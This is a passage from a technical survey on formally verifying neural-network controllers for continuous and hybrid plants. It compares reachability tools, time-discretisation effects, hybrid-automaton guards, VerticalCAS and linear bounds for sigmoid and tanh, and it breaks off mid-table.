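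For nonlinear continuous plants, NNV uses CORA, which can replace the plant with a linear one plus a bounded error. Near a point x*, a smooth function f equals its linear approximation plus a remainder that depends on the second derivatives of f and the square of the distance from x*. CORA bounds this remainder over the current set and treats it as an unknown input to the linear plant, whose motion it can enclose as before. The set moves during the step, so CORA first estimates a region large enough to contain the whole motion, then checks that the result stays inside it.

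For the pendulum's gravity term, 2 sin x₁, the tangent at the midpoint of the initial range of angles, 1.0 to 1.175, is off by at most 0.0071 over that range. On the range from 0 to 1.175, which is 6.7 times wider, the bound is 45 times larger because the error grows with the square of the width. If a set grows too large, the solver can split it or use a higher-order expansion. NNV's documentation lists a maximum allowed error among the settings that NNV passes to CORA.

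*Taylor-model integration* instead builds a polynomial in time and the initial state. JuliaReach has its own implementation, and CROWN-Reach uses the Flow* library. One way to build the polynomial is to start with a rough guess for the path, substitute it into the right-hand side of the differential equation and integrate. In the example, the command stays at −2x₀, so the equation is dx/dt = x − 2x₀. The guess x = x₀ gives x₀(1 − t). Repeating the step gives x₀(1 − t − t²/2) and then x₀(1 − t − t²/2 − t³/6). At t = 0.5 and x₀ = 1, the last polynomial equals 0.354, close to the true value of 0.351.

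The solver still has to prove a bound on the error. It picks an interval, say [−0.006, 0] for x₀ between 0 and 1, adds it to the polynomial and repeats the integration. The new polynomial term contributes at most 0.0026 and the integrated interval at most 0.003, so the new error interval lies inside the one it picked. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true path stays within the polynomial plus the picked interval for the whole step.

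JuliaReach has separate settings for the order of the expansion in time and in the initial state. On every benchmark for which Sasaki and colleagues give these settings, the order was 3 or 5 in time and 1 in the initial state. The polynomials were therefore linear in the initial state, and JuliaReach had to split the initial set where that was too coarse. For TORA's ReLU controller, it split the set into 240 boxes.

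In its simplest form, immrax tracks the faces of a box that contains the state. A run can leave the box only through a face, so it is enough for each face to move outwards at least as fast as any run on that face. If the state lies in [a, b] and the network reacts continuously, a tool that uses only the range of commands must set db/dt = b − 2a and da/dt = a − 2b. The width b − a then grows by a factor of 4.5 in 0.5 s. With the linear relation u = −2x, the equations become db/dt = −b and da/dt = −a, and the width shrinks to 0.607 times its initial value over the same period, exactly as in the real loop. A more recent algorithm in immrax moves the faces of a polytope instead of a box.

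OVERTVerify and OvertPoly use piecewise linear surfaces to enclose the function f, but these surfaces don't enclose the trajectory that f produces. The tools therefore need a discrete-time plant, and a user with a continuous-time plant has to discretise it first.

Even small nonlinear terms can make verification much slower. Tran and colleagues analysed six cruise control scenarios, once with a discrete linear plant and once with a continuous plant that included air drag. The linear cases took 84 s in total and the nonlinear ones about 1,900 s.

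### Disturbances and uncertain parameters

Bounded disturbances can act on the plant or on its sensors. CORA's online documentation has separate terms for a disturbance on a linear plant and for noise in its sensors. Everett and colleagues also allow both. They assume the noise comes from an unknown distribution with known bounds, and their calculation uses only the bounds.

Sensor noise ν enters through the network, which receives x + ν instead of x. In the discrete example of the previous section, the loop was x⁺ = x + 0.5u with u = −x. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5ν, and the enclosure settles at a half-width of 0.1 instead of shrinking to zero.

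The verdict can also depend on whether a disturbance can change during a run. Consider an undamped spring, dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x + w, that starts at rest at x = 0 with w between −1 and 1. Under a constant disturbance, x never exceeds 2. If the disturbance switches between 1 and −1 after every half-swing, x reaches 2, then −4, then 6, and the swings keep growing. A proof for all constant disturbances therefore does not cover varying ones.

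The competition's tools differ in how they model the unicycle's disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, while CLIPPER allows a new value at every step. Assuming a constant probably has little effect here, since with unchanged commands the error shifts the unicycle by at most 0.005 in 10 s. But the margin is not large, because JuliaReach's simulations reach the goal only at the last moment.

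An uncertain parameter, such as a mass known only to within 10%, can enter as an extra state p with dp/dt = 0. For the pendulum, the factor 8 in front of the torque would become a constant between 7.3 and 8.9. But p then multiplies the command, which makes even a linear plant nonlinear. The product also falls outside the form that CLIPPER accepts, in which a fixed matrix multiplies the commands. CORA accepts uncertain parameters directly, according to *Manual* by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues.

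### Learned plants

If no equations are available for the plant, an engineer can train a neural network g on recorded data and use it as the right-hand side of dz/dt = g(z). This model is called a *neural ordinary differential equation*. Any tool for nonlinear plants could accept it in principle, but g is much longer than the usual textbook formula.

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, extended NNV to such plants. They trained two replacements for the cruise control plant on simulation data, one linear and one nonlinear, and kept the same neural network controller. NNV proved the loop safe with all three plants, taking 14.9 s with the original, 0.86 s with the linear replacement and 998.7 s with the nonlinear one. The original plant gave the tightest enclosure and the linear replacement the loosest.

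Running time also rises steeply with the number of states. On a learned model of a damped oscillator, the fastest of their four methods took 34 s, 146 s with one extra state, and 441 s with two. The other three methods exceeded the two-hour limit with two extra states. Flow* timed out on every nonlinear learned model they gave it, whereas JuliaReach was usually the fastest tool. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five parameter settings per benchmark and say experts might get better results from the tools. A fourth tool in the comparison, GoTube, gives bounds that hold only with a stated probability, so its results are not proofs in the sense used here.

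A proof about a learned plant applies to the real process only as far as the model is accurate. The cruise control experiment compared the enclosures of the learned plants with those of the original, which does not bound the difference between individual runs. The October 2025 release of CORA addresses part of this problem. According to CORA (2025), it can identify a model from data and establish *reachset conformance*, which means that the model's reachable sets contain the measured behaviour. This covers the recorded runs, but a new run may still fall outside those sets.

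### Delays, algebraic constraints, random noise and partial differential equations

None of NNV's five plant classes includes delays, algebraic constraints, random noise or partial differential equations. The competition's general form, dx/dt = f(x, u), also excludes them.

Tools can handle some of these plants if the model is reformulated. If a command takes two control periods to reach the plant, two extra states can store the commands in transit. A delay inside the plant is harder to handle when dx/dt depends at every moment on an earlier state, because the full state is then the plant's trajectory over the delay period rather than a finite list of numbers.

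*Algebraic constraints* are equations without derivatives that the state must always satisfy, such as the balance of currents in an electrical network. CORA appears to support them for plants without a neural network controller. Its file listing on MathWorks includes a class named nonlinDASys with a routine for finding a consistent initial state, a typical step for differential-algebraic equations. CORA has a separate class for loops with a neural network, and Sasaki and colleagues mention only linear and nonlinear plant dynamics when they describe its closed-loop method. None of the 12 competition benchmarks has an algebraic constraint.

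The tools accept random noise only as a bounded set. A normal distribution has no bounds, so the user has to cut it off. With a cutoff of four standard deviations, about one in 800 runs of twenty independent draws would include a value beyond the cutoff, and the proof would not cover those runs.

In a partial differential equation, the state is a function of position, such as the temperature along a rod. Dividing the rod into 100 short segments gives a plant with 100 states, described by ordinary differential equations. Verifying this may be feasible if the plant is linear, since Everett and colleagues analysed a system with 270 states, but the proof would apply to the segmented model and not to the rod.

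### Three treatments of time

The result depends on the plant's differential equation, when the controller reacts, and how the model advances the plant between readings. The one-state example, dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, behaves differently under each of the three common treatments of time. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies the state over one period of length h.

| Loop | Factor over one period | h = 0.5 | h = 1.5 |
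|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-and-hold | 2 − eʰ | 0.351 | −2.48 |
| Forward Euler | 1 − h | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Continuous feedback | e⁻ʰ | 0.607 | 0.223 |

*Forward Euler* is the simplest way to turn a differential equation into a discrete plant. It computes the rate of change at the start of the period and applies it until the end, so x⁺ = x + h f(x, u). *Continuous feedback* means the controller updates its command at every instant.

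All three loops start from x = 1 with a rate of −1. Under continuous feedback, the control command shrinks as the state falls, so x falls more slowly and the rate is −0.607 by the end of the period. Under sample-and-hold, the command stays at −2 while the plant's own positive contribution to the rate shrinks, so x falls faster and the rate reaches −1.649. Under Euler discretization, the rate stays at −1 throughout.

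Starting from x = 1, the requirement that x be at most 0.55 after 0.5 s holds under sample-and-hold and under Euler but fails under continuous feedback. If x must instead be at least 0.4, only the sample-and-hold loop fails. So none of the three can safely replace another. With a control period of 1.5 s, the sample-and-hold loop even becomes unstable, with the state changing sign and more than doubling in size every period, while the other two loops settle towards zero.

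The differences shrink as the control period gets shorter. With a period of 0.05 s, the state after 0.5 s is 0.591 under sample-and-hold, 0.599 under Euler and 0.607 under continuous feedback. All three now exceed the limit of 0.55, but if the limit were 0.595, sample-and-hold would still meet it and the other two would not.

A digital controller holds its command between readings, so the sample-and-hold loop with a continuous plant is usually the closest model of the deployed system. For a linear plant, the matrix exponential gives a discrete plant that matches this loop exactly at every reading. Tran and colleagues used this conversion, known as a *zero-order hold*, for their linear cruise control plant. A discrete model still omits the motion between readings, so verification can miss a brief violation.

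### Cases in which the verdict changed

The single pendulum meets its specification under sample-and-hold but fails it under immrax's continuous feedback. A rough calculation suggests why. From its worst starting point, an angle of 1.175 and a velocity of 0.2, the beam needs a constant acceleration of −2.2 radians per second squared to reach an angle of 1 in 0.5 s. It would then cross the limit at 0.9 radians per second, or 0.045 radians per control period, so even a slight delay in braking could leave it outside the band at 0.5 s. If the network's command weakens as the beam speeds up towards upright, a held command pushes slightly harder than a continuously updated one, as in the one-state example.

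Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control, in which a rigid body must avoid an unsafe orientation, as a second benchmark where continuous feedback changed the result. Their results table lists immrax's verdict as falsified, but their text says that immrax verified the benchmark. The other three tools verified it. On the four remaining instances for which immrax has a result (cruise control, the robust navigation controller and two TORA controllers), its verdict matches the other tools' verdicts.

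Akinwande and colleagues ran the benchmarks in discrete time, using forward Euler with one step per control period, as the organisers required. They mark four instances as not meeting their specifications: the pendulum, the airplane, TORA with the sigmoid controller, and TORA with the tanh controller. In continuous time, three tools also falsify the airplane, but the competition's tools verify the other three instances. Akinwande and colleagues judged the instances from sampled runs, and they treat a run that misses a goal as only suggestive evidence.

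For the pendulum, the two specifications set the same limits on the angle. The discrete version checks them only at readings 10 to 20, which makes it easier to satisfy, so the difference must come from the plant. In an Euler step, the new angle depends on the old velocity, so each torque affects the angle one step late. At a constant acceleration of −2.2, the true angle after 0.5 s is exactly 1, but ten Euler steps give 1.0275. A controller that only just succeeds on the real pendulum would fail on the Euler version.

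TORA's goal is for the cart's position x₁ to lie in [−0.1, 0.2] and its velocity x₂ in [−0.9, −0.6] at some moment within 5 s. Both papers use this goal set, but Akinwande and colleagues check it only every 0.5 s. At those velocities the cart crosses the 0.3-unit position range in half a second or less, so the gap between checks alone could cause a run to miss the goal. The papers also scale the sigmoid controller's output differently. Akinwande and colleagues multiply it by 22 and subtract 11, while Sasaki and colleagues multiply it by 11.

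No controller could reach the goal in the Euler version, so neither difference is needed to explain the failure. Without the arm, the cart and spring form a pure oscillator, and in continuous time the distance r = √(x₁² + x₂²) from the origin stays constant. An Euler step of 0.5 s adds energy by multiplying r by √1.25, or about 1.118. The arm acts on the cart only through 0.1 sin x₃ and can change r by at most 0.05 per step. Every starting state has r of at least 0.864. After one step x₁ is close to −0.98, far outside the goal. After two steps r is at least 0.97 and keeps growing, but the farthest point of the goal has r = 0.922. The changed verdict on these two instances therefore comes from the discretisation and is not evidence about the controllers.

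The same calculation conflicts with a reported result for the third TORA instance, which has a ReLU controller and a control period of 1 s. The specification requires every state to stay in [−2, 2] for 20 s, and Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER and four other tools verified it in discrete time. With the Euler step of 1 s given in their appendix, r grows by a factor of about 1.41 per step. After three steps the cart's position lies between −3.1 and −2.1 whatever the network does, which violates the specification. Either the experiments used a different step or the reported result is wrong. Until this is settled, the discrete-time TORA results are weak evidence about any of the tools.

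A tool that verifies a system in continuous time can also be inconclusive in discrete time. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verify the quadrotor in continuous time, but neither gave a conclusive result on the Euler version. CORA had the same problem on attitude control, as did CROWN-Reach on cruise control. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code to run it in discrete time, so its inconclusive results may be partly due to that change.

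The verdict also changed in the cruise control study by Tran and colleagues, in which the lead car brakes much harder than in the competition. With the discrete linear plant, the controller was safe for lead speeds between 27 and 30 m/s and unsafe between 24 and 27. With the continuous plant and air drag, it was unsafe over the whole range. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the drag, because the network had trained on the linear model. But with unchanged commands, the drag would alter a car's speed by only about 0.2 m/s over 5 s and its position by about half a metre. It could reverse the verdict only if the safety margin was already small or the network reacted strongly to small changes in its inputs. The experiment also changed the treatment of time, so it cannot separate that effect from the effect of drag.

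A discrete-time proof can carry over to the real loop if the discrete model includes the error of the Euler step. Over a step of length h, that error is at most h²/2 times the largest second derivative of the path, and a tool can add this bound as a disturbance. In the one-state example the bound is 0.206, so the state after one period lies between 0.294 and 0.706. This range contains the true value of 0.351 but is too wide to prove the limit of 0.55. Ten Euler steps under one held command would reduce the total error to about a tenth, but the computation graph would have ten times as many plant steps. CLIPPER's equation has a disturbance term that could hold such a bound, but Akinwande and colleagues set the term to zero for the pendulum and TORA.

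## Which plants that jump between modes can be handled?

Some plants need more than one set of equations. A car's motion changes abruptly when an automatic brake engages, and a ball's velocity reverses when it hits the ground. A hybrid automaton can model such plants using several modes and rules for jumping between them.

### A braking car as a hybrid automaton

Suppose a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap d in metres and the closing speed v, the rate at which the gap shrinks. An automatic brake engages when the gap falls to 10 m. In the terms that Ivanov and colleagues use, the automaton has these parts:

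- The *modes* are "cruise" and "brake".
- The *flow* of a mode is its differential equation. In both modes dd/dt = −v. In cruise mode the network sets the acceleration, so dv/dt = u. In brake mode the brake overrides the network, and dv/dt = −4.
- An *invariant* must hold for as long as the plant stays in a mode. Here it is d ≥ 10 for cruise and d ≤ 12 for brake.
- A *guard* is the condition under which a jump may happen. The car may jump from cruise to brake when d ≤ 10, and back when d ≥ 12.
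- A *reset* changes the state during the jump. The car needs none, because neither the gap nor the speed changes abruptly. The bouncing ball in CORA's *Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* does need one, since its velocity changes instantly at the ground.

A guard only permits a jump, but an invariant can force one. The car has to brake at 10 m because cruise mode isn't allowed at smaller gaps. If the cruise invariant were d ≥ 9.5, the car could start braking at any gap between 10 and 9.5 m, and a proof would have to cover all of these. Schilling and Zimmermann note that a run can also be ambiguous when two guards hold at once. Their plant model avoids this by requiring exactly one guard to hold in every situation.

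### When part of the set crosses a guard

Suppose the car starts in cruise mode with a gap between 11.5 and 12.5 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, and the network commands no acceleration. After one second, the cruise equations alone give a gap between 9.5 and 10.5 m. But the cruise invariant requires a gap of at least 10 m, so only the runs with a gap between 10 and 10.5 m are still in cruise mode.

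The other runs reached the guard earlier, the first after 0.75 s. That run has been braking for a quarter of a second, so its gap is 9.625 m instead of 9.5 m and its closing speed has dropped to 1 m/s. The tool now has to follow two sets, one in cruise mode with gaps from 10 to 10.5 m and one in brake mode with gaps from 9.625 to 10 m. To find the brake-mode set, the tool has to intersect the moving enclosure with the guard, and CORA offers several methods for this.

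If every set straddles a guard once per control period, the number of sets doubles each period, so one set becomes 1,024 after ten periods and about a million after twenty, the length of the pendulum run. The actual number is often much lower because sets that miss the guards do not split. But an enclosure that is too large can touch a guard that no real run reaches, and the tool must then follow the extra branch. An "unknown" result on that branch can make the whole proof fail.

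Tools limit the number of sets by merging those in the same mode. In the example, all runs are in brake mode after 1.25 s. At that point, the first run to brake has a gap of 9.5 m and has stopped closing in, while the last has a gap of 10 m and is still closing at 2 m/s. Each run starts braking at 10 m and closes another 0.5 m before its closing speed reaches zero, so the gap never falls below 9.5 m.

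If the tool merges all these states into one box, the box also contains a gap of 9.5 m together with a closing speed of 2 m/s. From there the gap would shrink to 9.0 m, so the tool could not prove a minimum gap of 9.3 m. It could instead divide the half-second in which runs cross the guard into five parts and keep a box for each. The smallest gap would then be 9.32 m, enough for the proof. But if each box splits into five at every later crossing, there are 25 boxes after the second crossing and 125 after the third.

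Yang, Mo and Xiang (2023), in *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems*, use the same split-and-combine approach on a plant learned from data. They divide the state space into cells and train a small network for each cell to predict the plant's next state. These networks model the plant rather than control it. If the reachable set overlaps several cells, they pass each piece through its cell's network and combine the results.

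*Hybrid zonotopes* can keep the pieces separate without storing a long list. They extend the zonotope formula with linear constraints and with coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. Each of these coefficients can select between two alternatives, so ten of them can represent up to 1,024 convex pieces. But later checks, such as whether the set touches the unsafe region, can be hard because they can require searching through the combinations.

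*Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) tests the method on a version of the competition's pendulum. The pendulum has no guards, but its ReLU controller divides the set into pieces, as guards do. With starting angles from 0 to 1 radian, the method took about 40 minutes to compute one second of the loop's motion. Four other tools were run on the same angles with the settings used for a smaller initial set. The enclosures of CORA, JuliaReach and NNV diverged, and POLAR stopped after seven steps. NNV could finish when the initial set was split into 160 parts. On the smaller initial set, the hybrid zonotopes took 312 s, while CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR each took less than a second. More than 96% of the method's computing time went into simplifying the sets every three steps.

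### Jumps that follow the clock

A loop with a sample-and-hold controller also jumps, even if its plant has only one mode. To write such a loop as a hybrid automaton, we add a clock c with dc/dt = 1 and hold the command constant with du/dt = 0. The guard is c = h, where h is the control period, and the reset sets c to 0 and u to N(x). Every run reaches this guard at the same moment, so the whole reachable set jumps without splitting.

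Under this description, every sampled loop in the earlier sections is a hybrid system, so a method with "hybrid" in its name may not handle guards that depend on the plant's state. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) models the plant as a "simplified hybrid automaton", a set of labelled linear differential equations that the network interacts with periodically. In the slides for this thesis, Jiang writes the plant as dx/dt = Ax + Bu(t_k), a linear equation with no guard, in which the command is held constant between samples.

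Plants that switch on a fixed schedule are similarly easy to follow. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2018) describes switching by a sequence of time instants. When the sequence is known, all runs change mode at the same step. According to Jiang, the method still loses precision elsewhere because it replaces the polyhedra that make up the network's output set with their convex hull before passing the set to the plant. This error builds up quickly for large initial sets.

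Jumps that depend on the state can happen between two readings. If the network stays in control after such a jump, the plant follows the new mode's equations while still using a command the network computed for the old mode. A tool therefore has to check for guard crossings throughout each control period.

### Verisig turns the network into a hybrid automaton

Verisig, built by Ivanov and colleagues, rewrites the network as a hybrid automaton and combines it with the plant's automaton. A general tool for hybrid systems can then analyse the whole loop.

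The method relies on a property of the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose derivative is σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input z, define g(t) = σ(tz). Then

dg/dt = z g(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(z).

Solving this differential equation from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the neuron's output. For example, when z = 0.9, g rises from 0.5 to 0.711. Tanh neurons work the same way, except that dg/dt = z(1 − g²) and g starts at 0.

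Each hidden layer becomes a mode that lasts one unit of t. If each layer has N neurons, the automaton needs N states for their values g, N for their inputs z, one for t and one for each output. The inputs z stay constant within a mode. When t reaches 1, the reset computes the next layer's inputs as weighted sums of the current values, then returns every g to 0.5 and t to 0. An initial mode loads the network's inputs and a final mode holds its output, so a network with L layers, counting the linear output layer, has L + 1 modes.

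Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

If y₁ lies in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2], the first reset gives the two neurons inputs in [0.9, 1.4] and [0.9, 1.5]. After one unit of t, the neurons' values lie in [0.711, 0.802] and [0.711, 0.818]. The last reset multiplies these values by 3 and 5 and adds the results, so the command lies between 5.69 and 6.49. These limits are exact because all the weights are positive.

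The variable t measures progress through the network and has no physical meaning. The plant's state must stay constant while the network's modes run for the combined automaton to match a sample-and-hold loop. All jumps between layers happen at t = 1, so they do not split the set. A ReLU unit does not fit this scheme because its corner at zero would need a guard at z = 0, which depends on the state and could split the set at every unit.

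The encoding is exact, so any overestimation in the enclosure comes from the tool that solves the differential equations. Ivanov and colleagues tested the encoding with the Taylor-model tool Flow* on two systems.

The first was Mountain Car, a reinforcement learning exercise in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Its position p and velocity v change in discrete steps:

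p⁺ = p + v and v⁺ = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p).

The position must stay between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The plant is hybrid because it switches mode when a run would exceed one of these limits. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The car earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² per step. The specification required at least 90 points from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

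Ivanov and colleagues divided this range into 13 intervals and verified 12 of them in about three hours. The proof failed for the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, and they found that a run from −0.6 scores only 88. The fastest interval took 465 s to verify, while three near the ends of the range took 1,307 to 1,424 s. They attribute the longer times to branching when the car reaches its lowest permitted position.

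In the second study, a quadrotor with six states followed a planned path made of straight segments. Its network had two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and chose one of eight commands at each step. The quadrotor started up to 0.05 m off the plan in each horizontal direction and had to stay within 0.32 m of it for 30 steps. Ivanov and colleagues split the initial set into 16 squares and verified each one in 647 to 3,534 s. Here the choice of command caused the branching. When a set contained states with different commands, the tool had to follow each command, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

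The problem statement allows any hybrid automaton as the plant, but these two examples test only a small part of that range. Mountain Car switches only at its position and velocity limits. In the quadrotor study, the planned velocity changes in steps, while the aircraft's equations stay the same.

### NNV's hybrid plant class

HybridA, NNV's class for plants that switch between modes, is a wrapper around CORA's class for hybrid automata. The user supplies the dynamics and the number of modes, states and inputs, and a second class, HybridANNCS, connects the plant to a network. CORA follows the flows and intersects the sets with the guards. The flow of a mode can be any of CORA's continuous plant types, so the equations within a mode can be nonlinear.

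There is less evidence of how well the combination works. The step-by-step example in NNV's documentation uses a linear cruise control plant, and NNV's *Control Systems* uses a nonlinear one with a single mode. Tran and colleagues tested the original version on the ACAS Xu networks and cruise control. None of these examples tests what happens when a guard splits the set during a control period and the network must then process sets from two modes.

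CORA supports both hybrid automata and neural network controllers, but not every combination of the two works. The competition's aircraft benchmark revealed one such gap.

### VerticalCAS: switching between nine networks

VerticalCAS tells a pilot once per second how to avoid another aircraft. It has nine possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not descend" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". (The competition report mistakenly gives these rates in feet per second.) Each advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and the previous advisory determines which network runs. Its inputs are the relative altitude, the climb rate and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. It scores all nine advisories, and the one with the highest score becomes the new advisory.

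As a hybrid automaton, this system has nine modes, one for each previous advisory. The networks define the guards, since each guard is the region where a particular advisory has the highest score. Jumps occur only at the one-second readings. If the winning advisory differs between states in a set, the verifier has to split the set, in the worst case into nine parts at every step.

The pilot also chooses how hard to accelerate. After a "do not descend" advisory, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 ft/s². The specification requires the altitude difference to stay above 100 feet after each of the first ten steps, whichever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. With three options at every step, a single starting state could have up to 59,049 acceleration sequences.

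The organisers let tools simplify this by fixing one acceleration per step, either the middle option or the "worst" one, which moves the aircraft closest to the intruder. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions in 2026 and JuliaReach ran only the middle one. CORA and JuliaReach needed their custom code because neither has built-in support for discrete time with several controllers. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores at each step and checks whether the same advisory is selected across the entire set. If it is, no split is needed.

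The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the other aircraft. The benchmark tests four initial climb rates separately. The tools agreed wherever they ran the same version of the benchmark.

| Initial climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

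The second row shows why fixing the acceleration matters. Suppose the networks advise against descending for the first three seconds. With a constant upward acceleration a, the relative altitude after k seconds is h₀ + 22.5k − ak²/2. From h₀ = −129, the middle acceleration keeps the aircraft at least 102.8 feet apart over these three steps. With g/4, which the pilot may also choose, the separation falls to 97.7 feet after three seconds. This calculation assumes a particular advisory, but its results match both verdicts.

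The original specification covers every permitted acceleration, so the counterexamples refute it for three of the four climb rates. For −19.5 ft/s, the two verified results do not prove that it holds, because an acceleration that leaves the aircraft farther apart at one step could change a later advisory and lead to a different outcome. The running times, all below 0.4 s, also apply only to the simplified versions.

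*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes another way to verify collision avoidance networks, using proofs in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for hybrid programs.

### Guards in the other competition benchmarks

VerticalCAS is the only one of the 12 benchmarks that switches between modes. The other 11 each have a single set of differential equations, with no guards or resets. Even CartPole, which limits the cart's position to [−0.5, 0.5], doesn't specify what happens when the cart reaches the end of the rail.

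The category's title includes "Continuous and Hybrid Systems Plants", but its results don't show whether tools can handle plants that jump when their state crosses a guard between readings. A tool could solve all 12 benchmarks without being able to follow the braking car. CORA also takes part in competitions for hybrid systems, but the plants there have no neural network controller, so those results don't show whether it can handle guard crossings when there is one.

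Modelling may be one obstacle to creating such benchmarks. *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems* says that rewriting a physical model as a hybrid automaton can be difficult, especially defining the guards, invariants and resets. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reused the previous year's 12 benchmarks, and they suggest richer plant dynamics as one way to make future benchmarks harder.

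## Which feedforward controllers can be verified?

A feedforward controller turns its input into a command by alternating weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function, the *activation function*, applied to each sum. Zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds can all be carried through weighted sums without error, so how hard a controller is to analyse depends mostly on which activation functions it uses and how many neurons have a range of possible inputs over which the function is not linear.

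### What a tool needs from the controller

Every tool described so far calculates with the network's weights, so none can analyse a controller that an engineer can only query. ReachNN comes closest to doing so because it fits a polynomial to sampled outputs of the network, but it still requires the weights to bound how fast the output can change between samples.

The controller must also always return the same command for the same input. This excludes networks that keep learning in operation and policies that draw their actions at random. The training method makes no difference, because a trained network is just a list of weights. In the competition, the unicycle's network learned to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every reading, while the docking network was trained by reinforcement learning.

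The organisers distribute nearly all the networks in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks. A proof covers the network as the tool loaded it, so an error in reading the file could invalidate the result. Akinwande and colleagues converted the files for immrax and checked that the converted networks agreed with their own loader to within 0.0001.

### Exact analysis of ReLU networks

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero, so a tool can avoid approximation by treating the two sides separately. For example, a layer might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two units that receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The command is u = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Both units are *undecided*, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative.

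With star sets, the tool makes two copies of the square of inputs. It adds the constraint z₁ ≥ 0 to the first copy and sets the first unit's output there to z₁. It adds z₁ ≤ 0 to the second copy and sets the output there to 0. It then cuts each copy again at z₂ = 0. The cuts run along the diagonals of the square and leave four triangles, each with its own linear formula for the command.

| Triangle | z₁ | z₂ | Command |
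|---|---|---|---|
| Right | positive | positive | 2x₁ |
| Top | positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ |
| Bottom | negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ |
| Left | negative | negative | 0 |

Some layers produce fewer pieces. If the second unit's input were x₁ + x₂ + 1, it would be positive wherever the first unit's input is, so the second unit would split only the half where z₁ ≤ 0.

Exact verification is practical for a single pass through a small network. Tran and colleagues checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Exact star sets took 1,371 s and decided every case, with 42 proofs and 3 counterexamples. Approximate star sets, which over-approximate each undecided unit instead of splitting on it, took 52 s but proved the property for only 29 networks. Zonotopes took 3 s and proved it for 2.

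In a closed loop, the pieces accumulate from one control period to the next. If every piece splits into four each period, there are about a million after ten periods and a trillion after twenty, although the real number is usually lower because smaller pieces leave fewer units undecided. The exact method of Tran and colleagues produces many pieces, but it gives the complete set of starting states that lead to a violation. With a nonlinear plant, exact computation is partly wasted because the next plant step introduces an approximation anyway.

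Mixed-integer programs, which encode the same choice as a 0-or-1 variable, can encode only piecewise linear activation functions. When Akinwande and colleagues compared discrete-time tools on 12 instances, this restriction ruled out seven for OvertPoly and OVERTVerify. Two of these, the navigation controllers, were excluded because of a single tanh layer at the output, although their hidden units are all ReLU. An eighth instance, the airplane, has a pure ReLU network with 220 hidden units, but its 12 states and 6 commands make the encoding too large for either tool.

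Both tools verified the unicycle, in 3,941 s and 16,348 s. CLIPPER, which bounds the ReLU units instead of encoding them, took 79 s. The controller encoding may explain only part of this difference, because OvertPoly also uses 0-or-1 variables for the plant.

How hard a network is to analyse depends more on its number of undecided units than on its total number of units. The unicycle's network has 500 ReLU units, but CLIPPER's first pass found only 7 undecided. Seven flat cuts divide a four-dimensional set of states into at most 99 pieces, whereas 500 could produce about 2.6 billion. A wide network can therefore be easy to analyse if the set of states is small enough to leave most units on one side of zero.

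### Linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh have no linear segments, so splitting them into linear pieces never represents them exactly. NNV's exact method therefore excludes them, while its approximate method uses bounds that enclose their curves. Verisig converts these units exactly into differential equations, but the solver for those equations has to approximate.

The linear bounds on a curve depend on which way it bends. Li and colleagues give the rule for the sine function, and it carries over to tanh, which also bends downwards for positive inputs and upwards for negative ones. Where the curve bends downwards, the chord between its endpoints is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. On [0, 1], for example, the chord of tanh is 0.762z, and the tangent with the same slope is 0.082 higher. Where the curve bends upwards, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent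 is a lower bound.

On [−1, 1] the curve bends both ways, and both bounds are tangents. The tightest upper line through the left endpoint (−1, −0.762) touches the curve again near z = 0.46, and the lower line mirrors it. The result is

0.816z − 0.055 ≤ tanh z ≤ 0.816z + 0.055.

The same bounds apply to the sigmoid, because σ(z) = 0.5 + 0.5 tanh(z/2). For z in [−2, 2], σ(z) lies within 0.028 of the line 0.5 + 0.204z.

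Splitting the range helps less than it does for ReLU, where a single split at zero removes the gap between the lines. Here the gap is about 0.11 on [−1, 1] and 0.082 on each half, and splitting each half again reduces it to at most 0.023.

### Polynomial and quadratic alternatives

Polynomials can follow the curve of an activation function, but how closely depends on how the tool chooses them. The following table compares several approximations of tanh on [−1, 1].

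| Approximation | Formula | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
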